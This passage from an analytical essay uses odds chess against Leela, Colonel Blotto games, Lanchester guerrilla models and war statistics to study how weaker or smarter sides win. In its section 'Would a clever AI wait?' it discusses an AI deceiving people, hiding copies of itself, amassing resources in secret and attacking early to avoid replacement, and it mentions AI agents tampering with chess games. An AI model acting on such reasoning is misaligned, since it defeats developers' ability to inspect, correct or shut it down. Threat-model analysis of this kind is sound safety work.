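titotal's strategy was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. An even exchange leaves the difference in material alone but raises the ratio. If titotal and Stockfish traded off all their bishops and knights, the count went from 39 against 30 to 27 against 18, and a 30% advantage became 50%. Kaufman gives the same reasoning from the other side: it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. Hirshleifer's difference form, in which only the gap between the two sides' resources counts, would make these exchanges pointless. On this question, chess looks more like the ratio form.

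Exchanges also simplify the position. With fewer pieces on the board, there are fewer possible tricks, and a human can check most of them. Shin Jin-seo's quiet games against KataGo followed a similar plan. The five human wins in Jerusalem came from simplifying into endgames that Leela could not save. Every winner had an accuracy score of at least 97% on Lichess, although some players lost with 90% or more. These scores make winning look harder than it was, because Lichess deducts points for moves that reduce a player's winning chances, and a player who stays far ahead throughout loses few points.

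Leela does the opposite and avoids equal trades where it can. It keeps the position complicated until the human makes a serious mistake. In the queen-for-knight games, it also often aimed for closed positions, where rows of blocked pawns left the human's queen with little to attack unless the human gave back some material. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average. Some players reached endgames still a piece ahead but failed to win them.

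A piece's value therefore depends on when its owner can use it. titotal was puzzled that rook odds were so much harder than two-bishop odds, since a rook counts for 5 points and two bishops for 6. But the rook sits in a corner for the whole opening, so the game starts as if the two sides were equal, and Stockfish often won back most of the difference before the rook could join in. The Leela games led Kaufman to new values for the starting position: 3 for a knight, 3.5 for a bishop, about 4 for a rook and 8 for a queen, counting the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) had put a rook at 4.6 and a pair of bishops at 7. On either scale, titotal's two-bishop handicap was more than two pawns larger than the rook handicap.

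### How far the analogy goes

Odds chess removes only one assumption of fixed-contest models, that a single number can represent each side's strength. Both players still see the whole board and take turns, so a program that thinks a thousand times faster gets only one move at a time. Neither can hide its pieces or recruit the other's. Some AI agents have tampered with a chess game to win, but Leela can make only legal moves. Most of these restrictions seem to hurt the side that relies on skill, which is why many readers of titotal's post thought chess would understate a smarter opponent's advantage in the real world.

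Other features of the game favour Leela. Its developers could rehearse the conflict from the same starting position hundreds of thousands of times against good imitations of the enemy. A newcomer to a real conflict would have no such practice, or would have it only in simulations that might be wrong. The side with more force also can't build more pieces or call in a second player, and it loses everything if its king falls, however many pieces it has left. In a real conflict, commanders with the larger army usually have more ways to recover from a mistake.

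People can also practise against Leela, which doesn't learn from its losses between updates. In the Go experiments, the attackers used that kind of advantage to make a win nearly certain. Practice has helped human players much less, and they have not yet found an easy way to win. David Paravyan, a strong grandmaster, played well over a hundred blitz games at knight odds before he won one. Xiong said that his many earlier bullet games at queen odds had helped him, and he did better after his first day.

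Humans playing Leela at odds have a fairly easy way to avoid losing. The developers configured Leela to treat its opponent as strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so when the opening goes badly for Leela, it often lets the human force a draw by repeating moves. In Jerusalem, the weaker players tended to accept these draws and the stronger ones played on, which partly explains why Leela's performance rating was higher against titled players (2417) than against the whole field. After Nakamura's rook-odds match, an amateur with a Lichess rating of 2082 played fourteen games under similar conditions. In several of them, he blocked the position with his pawns and then moved his king back and forth until the game was drawn. He drew five games and won none. Nakamura, who was trying to win, also drew five of his fourteen games and won two.

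## Choosing the arena

Before Leela and Nakamura could play at odds, people had to agree on a handicap and a clock, and each of those choices could shift the expected result by hundreds of rating points. A model can treat such choices as a first stage, in which one or both sides settle on an arena from a menu. In the second stage they compete there, and an ordinary fixed-contest formula gives each side's chance of winning. To solve the model, one works backwards, finding these chances for every arena and then working out which arena the two sides would end up in if they knew them. A prediction about the whole dispute therefore also depends on the menu, the order in which the sides choose, and how much each knows about the arenas.

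### The best of ten arenas

This illustration uses invented numbers. Two sides are equally strong on average across ten arenas, but not within each one. Their Elo gap in each arena is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 200. If a third party picks the arena at random, each side wins half the time.

If one side can pick the arena, it can expect a lead of about 308 points in its best one, because the largest of ten such draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. By the Elo formula, that lead gives an 85% chance of winning. Averaging the chance itself over many possible sets of arenas gives about 84%, because an unusually good set raises the chance less than an unusually bad one lowers it. The chooser's advantage comes entirely from the choice, since it is no better than its opponent overall.

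The gain rises slowly with the length of the menu, from 113 points with two arenas to 502 with a hundred and 648 with a thousand. But it is directly proportional to the spread. At a standard deviation of 50, picking the best of ten adds only 77 points, or a 61% chance. Nobody has measured the spread for real disputes, so the standard deviation of 200 is a guess. Ten slightly different blitz formats would presumably differ by much less. But Leela did nearly 600 points worse at rook odds when human players had a longer clock, and that single change to the terms would be about three standard deviations of 200.

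The same arithmetic applies to a player who is behind. A player who trails by 400 points on average has a 9% chance of winning in a typical arena, but 37% in the best of ten arenas. A player who trails by 308 points on average can expect even odds there.

All this assumes that the chooser knows the gaps. Suppose instead that it has an estimate for each arena, and that the errors in these estimates also have a standard deviation of 200, as large as the real variation. If σ is the real spread and τ the spread of the errors, the expected gain from picking the highest of ten estimates is

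1.54 × σ²/√(σ² + τ²)

which comes to about 218 points, or a 78% chance. The chooser's own estimate for that arena will average 435 points, which would mean a 92% chance. A side that takes the highest of several noisy estimates at face value will usually be disappointed, because it tends to pick an arena where the error was in its favour. If the errors are twice as large as the real variation, the gain falls to 138 points.

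Choosing an arena is therefore partly a skill, separate from being good in any particular arena. The researchers who beat KataGo found its weaknesses by training a program against a copy of it, and an agent with nothing to practise on would have had to guess what they were.

### Vetoes and the last word

Opponents can seldom dictate terms to each other. Let the opponent in the illustration strike out some arenas before the choice, and let both sides know all the gaps exactly. The opponent will strike the chooser's best arenas first:

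| Who decides | Chooser's average lead | Winning chance |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser picks freely | +308 | 85% |
| Opponent strikes one arena first | +200 | 76% |
| Opponent strikes two | +131 | 68% |
| Opponent strikes three | +75 | 61% |
| Opponent strikes five | −25 | 46% |
| Opponent picks freely | −308 | 15% |

A single veto removes about a third of the gain. Three remove three quarters of it.

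Choosing last works in much the same way. Suppose one side lists three arenas and the other picks one. The first side will list its three best arenas, and the opponent will pick the third best, which gives the first side a lead of 131 points, the same as if the opponent had struck out two. If the sides take turns striking arenas until one is left, they end up near the middle of the list. With ten arenas there are nine strikes, so the side that goes first gets one more strike than the other and finishes about 25 points ahead.

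Vetoes are weaker when the menu is long. One strike takes 108 points from the chooser when the menu has ten arenas, but only about 70 when it has a hundred. Vetoes weaken further if the chooser can keep thinking of new arenas after the opponent has used up its strikes. This could realistically happen in a rich domain, meaning a setting too large and irregular for anyone to search all its best strategies or rule out surprising ones. A power to refuse any proposal would then protect the opponent better than a fixed number of strikes, although refusing may leave the dispute unsettled. Who writes the menu is a matter of agenda control, which belongs with changes to the rules.

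### Who gains from luck

Arenas also differ in how much luck they involve. In the ratio form, more luck means a lower decisiveness, r. If one side has four times the other's resources, its advantage is 360 Elo points larger at r = 2 than at r = 0.5, so given those two options it would choose r = 2, while the weaker side would choose r = 0.5.

Longer matches have the same effect as a higher r. A player who wins 60% of single games wins 65% of best-of-three matches and 73% of best-of-nine matches. A weaker player should therefore ask for one game and a stronger player for a long series.

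Luck alone can't make an underdog the favourite, though. If only force matters, its chance of winning stays below a half however low r is. To get past a half, the underdog needs an arena that rewards something it is better at.

For this reason, more luck can help or hurt a side with more skill and less force. The side described earlier, with a quarter of its opponent's force and a separate skill term, λ, of 2, is an even match at r = 0.5, and its chance of winning rises towards 67% as r approaches zero. Lowering r makes the result less sensitive to force without changing the skill term, so this side wants r as low as possible. If skill instead multiplies the value of each soldier, lowering r weakens both advantages together. A side with a quarter of the soldiers, each worth eight of the enemy's, then has twice the enemy's effective force, so it is the favourite and wants a high r. If each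 soldier is worth only two of the enemy's, the side has half the effective force and wants a low r. Predicting which arena an agent would choose therefore requires knowing whether more luck would weaken only the advantage in force or the advantage in skill as well.

Often a tournament organiser or a court, rather than the two sides, sets the level of luck, and it may have its own aims. In *The Optimal Accuracy Level in Asymmetric Contests*, Zhewei Wang (2010) treats r as the accuracy with which a contest designer picks out the better contestant. If the contestants differ enough in ability, there is a best level of accuracy for the designer, and it falls as the difference grows.

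A designer who wants both sides to try hard has a good reason to make the result less sensitive to effort when one side is much abler, because an underdog with no hope stops trying, and then the favourite can relax too. Suppose two contestants value a prize equally but differ in their cost of effort. If the abler one's cost per unit is a quarter of the other's, total effort in the ratio form is highest when r, the exponent on effort, is about 1.1. If it is a tenth, the best r is about 0.67. The favourite wins 82% of the time in both cases, whereas with r fixed at 1 its chance would have risen from 80% to 91%. Beyond a certain gap, a designer who sets r this way cancels out any further improvement in the favourite's ability. Real organisers have blunter tools, such as a cap on how much of some input each side may use. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) describes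 work in which such a cap tends to make the result less sensitive to effort.

### Colonel Blotto

The contests so far have each taken place in one arena, but many conflicts spread over several at once, as when parties campaign in different states or a company defends many servers. The standard model of these conflicts is the Colonel Blotto game. Paarporn and Marden trace the game to a 1921 paper by Émile Borel and its name to a memorandum that Gross and Wagner wrote for the US Air Force in 1950. The case of unequal forces on more than two battlefields remained unsolved until Brian Roberson's work in 2006.

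In the basic game, two commanders divide their forces among n battlefields at the same time, without seeing each other's plans. Whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it for certain. Each commander wants to win as many battlefields as possible, and force left in reserve is worth nothing. Let k be the strong side's total force divided by the weak side's. For three or more battlefields, Roberson's results give the weak side's expected share of them:

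- zero, if k is at least n
- 2/n − 2k/n², if k is between n/2 and n − 1
- 1/(2k), if k is n/2 or less

The range between n − 1 and n has its own formula. The middle line comes from the corrected theorem in Roberson's *Errata* (2010).

Suppose the strong side has 100 units and the weak side has 20, so k is 5. If there are five battlefields, the strong side can send 20 units to each. The weak side can at most tie on one of them, so it wins nothing if ties go to the strong side. If there are 20 battlefields, the strong side has an average of only five units for each, and any fixed plan would leave some battlefields open to the weak side. In equilibrium, the strong side sends a random number of units between 0 and 10 to each battlefield. The weak side stays away from each battlefield with a probability of 80% and otherwise also sends between 0 and 10 units. On average, it wins half of the battlefields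 it contests, or 10% of the total.

Between these extremes, the strong side can guard some battlefields so heavily that the weak side has no hope of winning them. Roberson's formulas work out as follows:

| Battlefields | Number the strong side fully guards, on average | Weak side's share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5.6% |
| 7 | 3 | 8.2% |
| 8 | 2 | 9.4% |
| 9 | 1 | 9.9% |
| 10 or more | 0 | 10% |

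On seven battlefields, for example, the strong side fully guards three by sending 20 units to each, which leaves 40 for the other four. With ten or more, it has no units to spare for full guards, and adding battlefields no longer changes the weak side's share.

In this game, the larger force on a battlefield always wins it, so the weak side can win something only by randomizing where it fights. Kovenock and Roberson call this a "guerrilla warfare" strategy, although guerrilla war also includes refusing battle. If each battlefield is a raffle (r = 1), neither side gains by being unpredictable. Both spread their forces evenly over equally valuable battlefields, and the weak side wins a sixth of them (17%) on average, however many there are. People in a laboratory experiment behaved much like this. When the larger force won for certain, the weaker players left some battlefields empty at random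 and the stronger ones covered them all. When each battlefield was a raffle, both divided their resources equally across the battlefields.

The 10% also depends on the strong side using everything it has. Kovenock and Roberson describe a version in which each side can keep whatever it doesn't use. Take 20 battlefields worth one unit each, with 10 units of resources on one side and 2 on the other. The strong side now commits only about 4.5 of its 10 units, and the weak side's share rises to 22%. The strong side does better by holding back, because it comes out about 11 units ahead after subtracting what it commits, compared with 8 if it committed everything. A model that compared what the two sides own would predict less than half the share that the weak side actually wins.

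### Adding battlefields

If more battlefields help the weak side, it has a reason to create them. *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010) studies this with a two-stage model. Players can add battlefields in the first stage, then play Colonel Blotto on all of them in the second. The strong player never adds battlefields, but the weak player does once resources are unequal enough. The extra battlefields spread the strong player's forces more thinly, so the weak player outnumbers them on a battlefield more often. *A Three-Stage Colonel Blotto Game with Applications to Cyber-Physical Security* (Gupta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014) notes that both players in the two-stage model can add battlefields, at a cost.

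Roberson's payoffs roughly explain such a threshold. Suppose the sides share a prize of fixed size in proportion to the battlefields they win. As long as the force ratio is no more than half the number of battlefields, the weak side's share doesn't depend on the number of battlefields, so it has no reason to add more. With ten battlefields, a side outnumbered 4 to 1 gets 12.5% whether or not it adds any. A side outnumbered 8 to 1 gets 4%, and could raise that to 6.25% by adding six.

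How many battlefields the weak side should add depends on what each one costs. In the 5:1 case, starting from five battlefields, the sixth is worth 5.6% of the prize to the weak side, the seventh 2.6%, the eighth 1.2% and the ninth 0.5%. If each new battlefield costs 1% of the prize, the weak side should stop at eight. If each costs 6%, it should add none. The strong side loses exactly what the weak side gains, so it wouldn't add battlefields even if they were free.

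A prize of fixed size is a strong assumption. In Gupta and colleagues' own model, each new battlefield adds its own prize. Two players each fight the same adversary, for instance two companies defending their servers against one hacker. Each company can add servers at a cost that rises with the square of the number added. When the hacker has less force than either company, it may attack only one of them. The other keeps the full value of any server it adds, so it will add some if they are cheap enough, even though it is stronger than the hacker. Whether strong players avoid opening new battlefields therefore depends on whether those battlefields divide an existing prize or create a new one. An empire defending its borders is dividing an existing prize, while a firm entering new markets may well be creating a new one.

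It also matters how many battlefields a side needs. At 5 to 1, if each battlefield is a raffle and both sides spread their forces evenly, the weak side's prospects are:

| Battlefields | Expected share | Chance of a majority | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 17% | 7% | 42% |
| 7 | 17% | 2% | 72% |

A weak side that needs a majority should want a single battlefield. Kovenock and Roberson explain that adding battlefields to a majority contest makes the overall result less noisy, because luck averages out across them, as it does over a long chess match. But if the weak side needs only one success, it should want as many battlefields as possible. An attacker is in this position when a single failure would bring down a whole power grid or computer network.

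Defending such a network can use up much of its value even when the larger force always wins. Kovenock and Roberson present a result for this case, in which the defender must hold all n targets and each side's payoff is reduced by the force it uses. If the network is worth at least n times as much to the defender as breaking it is worth to the attacker, the attacker's expected net gain is zero. The attacker never strikes more than one target at a time, yet the defender's expected net gain is the value of the network minus n times the attacker's prize. With a network worth 10 and an attacker's prize of 1, the defender can expect to keep 7 with three targets and only 2 with eight.

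The strong side has countermeasures too. In *Complexity and Conflict*, Mickelsen studies a Blotto game whose battlefields fall into separate fronts. The strong side can permanently assign forces to each front before it distributes them among the battlefields. This gives up flexibility, but it turns each front into a smaller Blotto game, so the weak side can't randomise over the whole map. For some combinations of forces and fronts, the strong side does strictly better this way. The tactic matters much less when each battlefield is a raffle, because the weak side then has less need to be unpredictable.

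The weak side can't expect the same benefit from committing early. *When showing your hand pays off* (2020) models a contest in which one player may publicly place forces on a single battlefield before the main game, and the opponent then either matches them or withdraws. With two players, the weaker one never gains by doing this, however valuable the battlefield, because an announcement would give away the secrecy its share depends on.

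Moving second can help the weaker side. In *Managing asymmetric conflict*, Dunne, Garcia-Alonso and colleagues (2006) model an incumbent, such as a government or a dominant firm, facing poorer challengers. The incumbent commits its effort first. The challengers then decide how different from the incumbent to be, and each side then decides whether to attack or defend. Challengers can win by attacking in a way the incumbent hasn't prepared for, because its past investments have locked it in. Although the incumbent is stronger, its earlier spending helps determine which arena suits the challengers.

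### Less force, more skill

The two kinds of Blotto player differ only in force. If an agent has less force but uses it better, so that each of its 20 units is worth two of the opponent's 100, the effective ratio falls from 5:1 to 2.5:1. On five battlefields, where it could win nothing before, the agent now expects to win 20%. Without the extra skill, it could expect at most 10%, however many battlefields it added. The skilled agent gains nothing by adding more than five, because extra battlefields stop helping once the effective ratio is half their number.

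If each unit is worth ten of the opponent's, the agent is effectively the stronger side by 2 to 1. It expects to win 78% of the battlefields when there are three and 75% when there are four or more, so it would now rather fight on fewer fronts. The result that the weaker side adds battlefields therefore applies to the side with less effective force. An observer who counted only soldiers or money might expect a skilled agent to open new fronts when it would prefer to close some.

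Skill may also be easier to spread than force. A soldier can fight on only one battlefield at a time, but a better plan or better software can often be used on all of them at once. Kovenock and Roberson analyse a similar case, an investment that adds the same amount of force to every battlefield. Suppose ten battlefields are worth 5 each, and only one side can pay 10 for a system that adds 3 units of force to all of them. Force otherwise costs 1 per unit, so buying those 30 units separately would cost 30. In equilibrium, the side with access to the system expects to gain 20 after costs, and its opponent expects to gain nothing. In this example, neither side has a fixed budget, and the system works equally well on every battlefield. A skill that is useful only in some places, like the ring attack in Go, would give a smaller advantage.

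A single multiplier is still a crude way to represent skill. In *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (2025), the players first divide their soldiers among battlefields and then play a further game on each one, with payoffs that depend on how many soldiers each side sent there. A party might, for example, divide its money among state elections and then decide how to spend it within each state. This structure allows for two skills, putting resources in the right place and using them well there, and an agent could be excellent at one and ordinary at the other.

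The opponent's choices need as much attention as the agent's, because letting only the agent choose would build much of the conclusion into the model. Suppose the earlier agent, with a λ of 2 and a quarter of its opponent's force, faces a menu of three arenas, with r at 0.5, 1 and 2. With strength unchanged, the agent wins 50% of the time if it picks the arena, 11% if the opponent picks, and 33% if each strikes out one.

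It is still reasonable to expect a more skilled agent to choose better, but two sides with equal rights to choose can have very unequal knowledge of the arenas. Suppose that, in the earlier example with ten arenas, the opponent strikes out five and the agent picks from the other five. The agent wins 46% of the time if both know the gaps, but 79% of the time if the opponent understands the arenas so poorly that its strikes are effectively random.

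## Avoiding direct contest

A side that would probably lose a fight can sometimes avoid it by hiding, scattering, retreating or waiting. This is different from finding a better arena, where the two sides still compete and the weaker one hopes to win. An outnumbered Colonel Blotto player leaves some battlefields empty to win others, whereas a side that only avoids contest keeps what it has and gains time without winning anything.

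The value of avoiding a fight depends on what a side needs. Suppose it has a 9% chance of winning a fight and can avoid the fight four times out of five. If it only needs to survive, it succeeds 82% of the time. If it has to defeat its opponent, it succeeds only 2% of the time, so it would do better to fight. Avoidance makes sense for a side that only has to survive, or that has reason to think the odds will improve or the opponent will give up.

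### Fighting from cover

Guerrillas avoid only part of the contest. They shoot at the enemy, but from places where the enemy can't aim back. Deitchman modelled this in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962) by changing one of Lanchester's two equations for aimed fire. The hidden side can see its targets, so its hits depend only on how many of its own fighters are shooting. The exposed side has to fire into an area where it thinks the enemy is, so its hits also depend on how many fighters are there to be hit. With E exposed soldiers and H hidden fighters:

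exposed soldiers lost per minute = b × H

hidden fighters lost per minute = a × E × H

Here b is the number of soldiers that one hidden fighter hits per minute, and a is the chance per minute that one soldier's fire hits any particular hidden fighter. Dividing the first equation by the second shows that the exposed side loses b/(aE) soldiers for each fighter it hits. Adding up these losses over the whole battle, from starting numbers E₀ and H₀, gives

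a × (E₀² − E²)/2 = b × (H₀ − H)

The sides are evenly matched if they would run out of people together. Setting E and H to zero gives the parity condition:

H₀ = a × E₀²/(2b)

If a = 0.00002 and b = 0.1, meaning that each hidden fighter hits one soldier every ten minutes, then 1,000 exposed soldiers are an even match for 0.00002 × 1,000,000/0.2 = 100 hidden fighters.

Under Lanchester's rule for aimed fire, a tenfold advantage in numbers equals a hundredfold advantage in individual effectiveness, so concealment has to make up a factor of 100 here. The choice of a supplies a factor of 50, because each soldier initially hits 0.002 fighters per minute, a fiftieth of the rate at which each fighter hits soldiers. The remaining factor of two comes from area fire, because the surviving fighters get harder to hit as their comrades fall. Kress (2020), in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*,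 isolates this second effect. If the two sides start out equally effective per person, the exposed side must double its effectiveness, or bring 41% more soldiers, to draw level. The model therefore shows how well hidden the fighters must be to match ten times their number, but not that hiding actually gives them that much protection.

In Deitchman's model, unlike the ratio form, the outcome depends on the size of the two forces as well as their proportion. In the same area, 25 hidden fighters are a match for 500 soldiers, 20 times their number, while 400 fighters are a match for 2,000, only five times their number. The advantage shrinks because extra fighters in the same hiding place give the soldiers more to hit.

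Guerrillas can avoid this problem by spreading out. In *Lanchester Models of Guerrilla Engagements*, Schaffer (1967) calculates the effect of artillery from the rate of fire, the lethal area of each shell and the area the targets occupy. A battery that fires 15 shells per minute, each lethal over 600 square feet, hits about 18% of a force per minute if the force occupies 50,000 square feet, and about 2% if it occupies 500,000. Similarly, doubling the area in Deitchman's model halves a, which also halves the number of hidden fighters needed for parity.

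Separate hideouts may also help. If the 100 fighters split into four bands, each in an area as large as the original one, the army needs 500 soldiers per band, or 2,000 to attack them all at once. But if it can attack them one after another, 1,000 are still enough for parity, because the survivors of each fight can join the next. Kress describes a model of scattered strongholds in which survivors can't join later fights. Whether dispersal works therefore depends partly on how quickly the larger force can move.

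### When the hidden side is found

Suppose the soldiers in the example locate all 100 fighters at the start and can hit them as easily as the fighters hit the soldiers. The battle then lasts about a minute, and the army loses five soldiers. If the original evenly matched fight instead runs for 100 minutes, 500 soldiers and 25 fighters remain. If the soldiers find the fighters then, they will probably lose only one more person.

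Partial information also helps. Kress generalizes the model so that the exposed side knows where some of the fighters are. The increase in effectiveness it needs for parity falls from 100% with no information to 65% if it can locate a tenth of the fighters, 23% if it can locate half, and 7% if it can locate four fifths. These figures concern only the smaller advantage, which comes from survivors being harder to hit. If finding the fighters also makes each shot more accurate, information helps much more.

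Schaffer models an ambush in which the victims gradually work out where the shots are coming from. In one set of examples, 50 ambushers attack 100 soldiers. When no soldiers desert or surrender, the soldiers win if they reach 40% of their eventual accuracy within 15 minutes, or 20% within five. When one soldier deserts or surrenders for every two casualties, they typically need to reach 40% within five minutes. The ambushers can also do a lot of damage and then leave before the larger force can take advantage of its numbers. Schaffer chose the parameters for illustration, and he warns that such models can't predict how an insurgency will end, because they leave out politics and terror.

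These models also leave out civilians. In *Modeling Civilian and Militant Casualties in Asymmetric Wars*, Kress and MacKay (2025) object that Deitchman's model ignores those who die when an army fires at fighters hidden among them. Suppose militants make up 2% of a population and a third of the army's fire is accurately aimed at them, while the rest hits people at random. By the time the army has killed every militant, it has also killed about 4% of the civilians. Kress and MacKay apply their model to the war in Gaza, using casualty estimates that they call highly uncertain. Kress also describes a model in which civilian deaths strengthen the hidden side by bringing it new recruits.

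### Who wins unequal wars

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft 2001) is the best-known statistical study of wars between unequal sides. It examines 197 wars between 1800 and 1998, mostly from an established database. Arreguín-Toft measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, since strong states usually have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which it was still at least five times the weaker side's. This threshold is lower than it sounds, because a country with 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times as many soldiers would pass.

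He divided strategies into direct ones, which aim to destroy the enemy's forces or capture territory, and indirect ones, which aim to break the enemy's will. For the weaker side, the indirect strategy is guerrilla war. For the stronger side, it is what he calls barbarism, meaning systematic violations of the laws of war, such as killing civilians, and some bombing campaigns. He predicted that the stronger side would usually win if both sides used the same approach and lose if they used opposite ones. His list of cases gives these totals, leaving out one war that had not ended:

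| Approaches | Wars | Stronger side won | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 147 | 112 | 76% |
| Opposite | 22 | 8 | 36% |
| Not recorded | 27 | 19 | 70% |
| All | 196 | 139 | 71% |

The difference between the first two rows is too large to put down to chance. Opposite-approach wars also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years compared with 2.7. But because these wars are rare, knowing the approaches helps little in predicting winners. Someone who always bet on the stronger side would be right in 71% of the wars with recorded strategies, and switching to the weaker side whenever the approaches differed would raise that to 75%.

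The stronger side failed to win in 49 wars with recorded strategies, and in 35 of those both sides used the same approach. Some of the 35 were conventional victories by the side with fewer people and soldiers, such as Japan's over Russia in 1905 and Israel's in 1967. The Second Opium War is also among them, so the measure of strength evidently ranks Britain and France below China. That measure multiplies population by number of soldiers and ignores weapons, training and command. Many of these upsets are therefore better evidence of the effects of skill or better equipment than of avoiding battle.

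The study also does not directly test hiding. A bombing campaign against a country that defends itself conventionally counts as an opposite-approach war, although nobody is hiding, while Algeria's war of independence and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, two famous guerrilla successes, count as same-approach wars. Souva (2007), in *Arreguín-Toft, Ivan. How the Weak Win Wars*, a review of the later book version, complains that readers cannot tell from the published totals how often guerrilla war fails.

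Souva's other main objection is that leaders don't choose strategies at random. Mountains or forests may make guerrilla war possible and the country hard to occupy. A democracy may be less willing to use barbarism and quicker to tire of a war. Strategy could then be correlated with the result without causing it. Arms from abroad might be another hidden cause. Arreguín-Toft checked for outside support and found that weaker sides without any were still three times as likely to win when the two sides' approaches differed as when they matched. Souva replies that weaker sides can often buy modern weapons privately, which is hard to measure.

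The coding adds further uncertainty. If the strategies changed during a war, Arreguín-Toft used the last combination, although a side that is losing has more reason to change its strategy. If several combinations occurred at once, he used a rough average. His notes call the Vietnam War an opposite-approach war on balance, but his list codes it as a same-approach war. Moving it to the opposite-approach group would change the weaker side's record there from 14 wins in 22 wars to 15 in 23, which is nearly the same proportion. But if he misjudged the strategies or results of a handful of the 22 wars, the weaker side might no longer have a majority. The study gives fairly good evidence that the stronger side does worse when the strategies are mismatched, but much weaker evidence for how large the effect is.

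The stronger side has also failed more often over time. It failed to win 4 of the 32 wars that began before 1850 and 23 of the 44 that began in 1950 or later. Arreguín-Toft thinks this happened because major powers trained for fast tank warfare after the Second World War, while rebels elsewhere copied Mao Zedong's long guerrilla campaign in China. Opposite-approach wars rose from 6% to 22% of the total between the first and last of his four periods, but they account for only 7 of the 23 recent failures, so most of the trend must have other causes.

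### Unequal stakes

An older explanation is based on how much each side wants to win. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, noted that the rebels in Algeria and Vietnam could never have invaded France or the United States. The rebels were fighting for survival, while the foreign power could lose and carry on much as before. Its government therefore had to justify every additional soldier to people who had other uses for the money and the lives. Political limits kept the United States from ever having more than a quarter of one percent of its population fighting in Vietnam, so the rest of its strength did not count for much in the war.

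The rebels in such a war can therefore win without defeating the enemy's army, if they stay in the field until the enemy's public or politicians are unwilling to continue. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's summary: "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose." The French lost only 3% of their forces in Indochina at Dien Bien Phu, but the defeat left their government unable to continue the war. In Algeria, the French crushed the rebel organisation in the capital, partly by using torture, and still gave up the country within four years.

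Arreguín-Toft objects to the view that strong states lose because they have less at stake. Strong states often think a distant war is vital to them, as Britain did in South Africa because of the sea route to India. Unequal stakes also can't explain why some weak opponents collapse within weeks. And if a large gap in power by itself made the stronger side lose interest, strong states should have lost about as often in 1850 as in 1950.

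The two explanations are partly compatible, because Arreguín-Toft agrees that the United States left Vietnam under pressure at home. He adds that such pressure builds only when a war takes much longer than people expected, and that mismatched strategies usually cause the delay. Mack's account is still more useful for judging when a new opponent might give up. It implies that outlasting a stronger side works if that side can survive losing. A government fighting for its own survival has nowhere to withdraw to, and a long war gives it less reason to stop.

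### What waiting costs

Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and people who will feed and inform them. They also have to leave their farms, towns and families within the enemy's reach. When the British captured the first Boer capital in 1900, the Boer commanders were divided over whether to surrender. According to Arreguín-Toft, they fought on partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British camps, more than the soldiers killed on both sides combined.

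A stronger opponent can also overcome evasion by threatening something the weaker side won't give up. France considered guerrilla war after its army's defeat at Sedan in 1870, but surrendered when it faced losing Paris. The stronger side can also remove the hiding place. Russia spent decades fighting raiders in the Caucasus who disappeared into the forests of Chechnya, until it cut down the trees and brought up heavy artillery.

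The stronger side can disperse too. In Vietnam, some US Marine platoons joined local militias in the villages and patrolled outwards until they reached the area the next platoon had secured. This protected villagers from guerrilla attacks without bombarding them. Arreguín-Toft considers this approach effective but slow, and he thinks time favoured the guerrillas.

Waiting is most attractive to a side that is growing faster than its opponent. As an invented example, suppose a hidden side starts with a sixteenth of its opponent's resources and doubles them every month, while the opponent's stay the same. When it attacks, the ratio form with r = 1 gives its chance of winning. If the opponent discovers it first, it loses. Its best plan depends on the risk of discovery:

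| Risk of discovery per month | Best time to attack | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | after 6 or 7 months | 43% |
| 30% | after 4 months | 12% |
| 50% | at once | 6% |

If the opponent's resources double every month as well, waiting never helps, and the hidden side should attack at once or not at all. Arreguín-Toft's figures can't show how often a weaker side catches up in this way, because he excluded the few wars in which the balance of forces moved sharply towards equality. They also leave out disputes in which the weaker side hid or gave in so early that no war took place.

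### Would a clever AI wait?

In odds chess, Leela can't delay the game until it has another queen. Some critics of titotal's experiment see this as a major flaw in the comparison with AI. They argue that an AI with more intelligence but fewer resources than its opponents would cooperate, find allies, deceive people, hide copies of itself and collect resources in secret rather than start an open war, as a sensible human in its position would. To expect it to attack while badly outmatched is to assume that it has overlooked options that are obvious to us.

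On this view, military force would matter only in a narrow range of cases. If people catch a dangerous AI in the laboratory, they can switch it off without an army. By the time stopping it would take an army, it has probably had time to hide, and governments might disagree about whether to act at all.

A related argument applies even if AI is no smarter than people. If companies run millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities and a shared hostile aim, the systems could behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grow. Would-be revolutionaries often hold back in the same way from small uprisings that would fail. The AIs would still depend on computers that people could seize or destroy, so they would need to house them in premises that looked like ordinary human property, preferably in many places.

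One reply is that the danger may begin in the narrow range. An AI can know a great deal and talk to the public every day without having access to its own weights, the numbers that make up its trained network. Until it can copy them, it can't move to other computers, and its developers can inspect, retrain or replace it. During that period the contest is much more even, and the developers' physical control over the computers is a large advantage. Each attempt to gather resources or recruit a helper gives people another chance to notice, and a single system that acts too early could expose the rest.

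The argument from hiding shows that a clever agent is unlikely to choose an open attack at terrible odds as its first move, but not that hiding would succeed or that attacking early is a mistake. In the invented example, a side that faces a 50% risk of discovery each month does best by attacking immediately, although it will probably lose. An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon could be in the same position.

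## Changing the rules

A player who can't avoid a game or move it to a better arena may still be able to change how it works. The player could get the rules changed, for example by persuading a chess federation to count every draw as a win for Black. This takes authority, or influence over someone who has it. With enough ingenuity, the player could instead find a move that the rules allow only because nobody thought to forbid it. A player can also break a rule that everyone understands, such as by shifting a piece while the opponent is looking away, which takes a willingness to cheat and some chance of getting away with it.

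A player may be good at one of these and bad at the others. The program that beat KataGo by getting it to pass too early had found a loophole, but it could no longer beat KataGo once the researchers closed it. When people disagree about whether an AI system cheated at a game, they are often also disagreeing about which of these acts took place.

### Who sets the agenda

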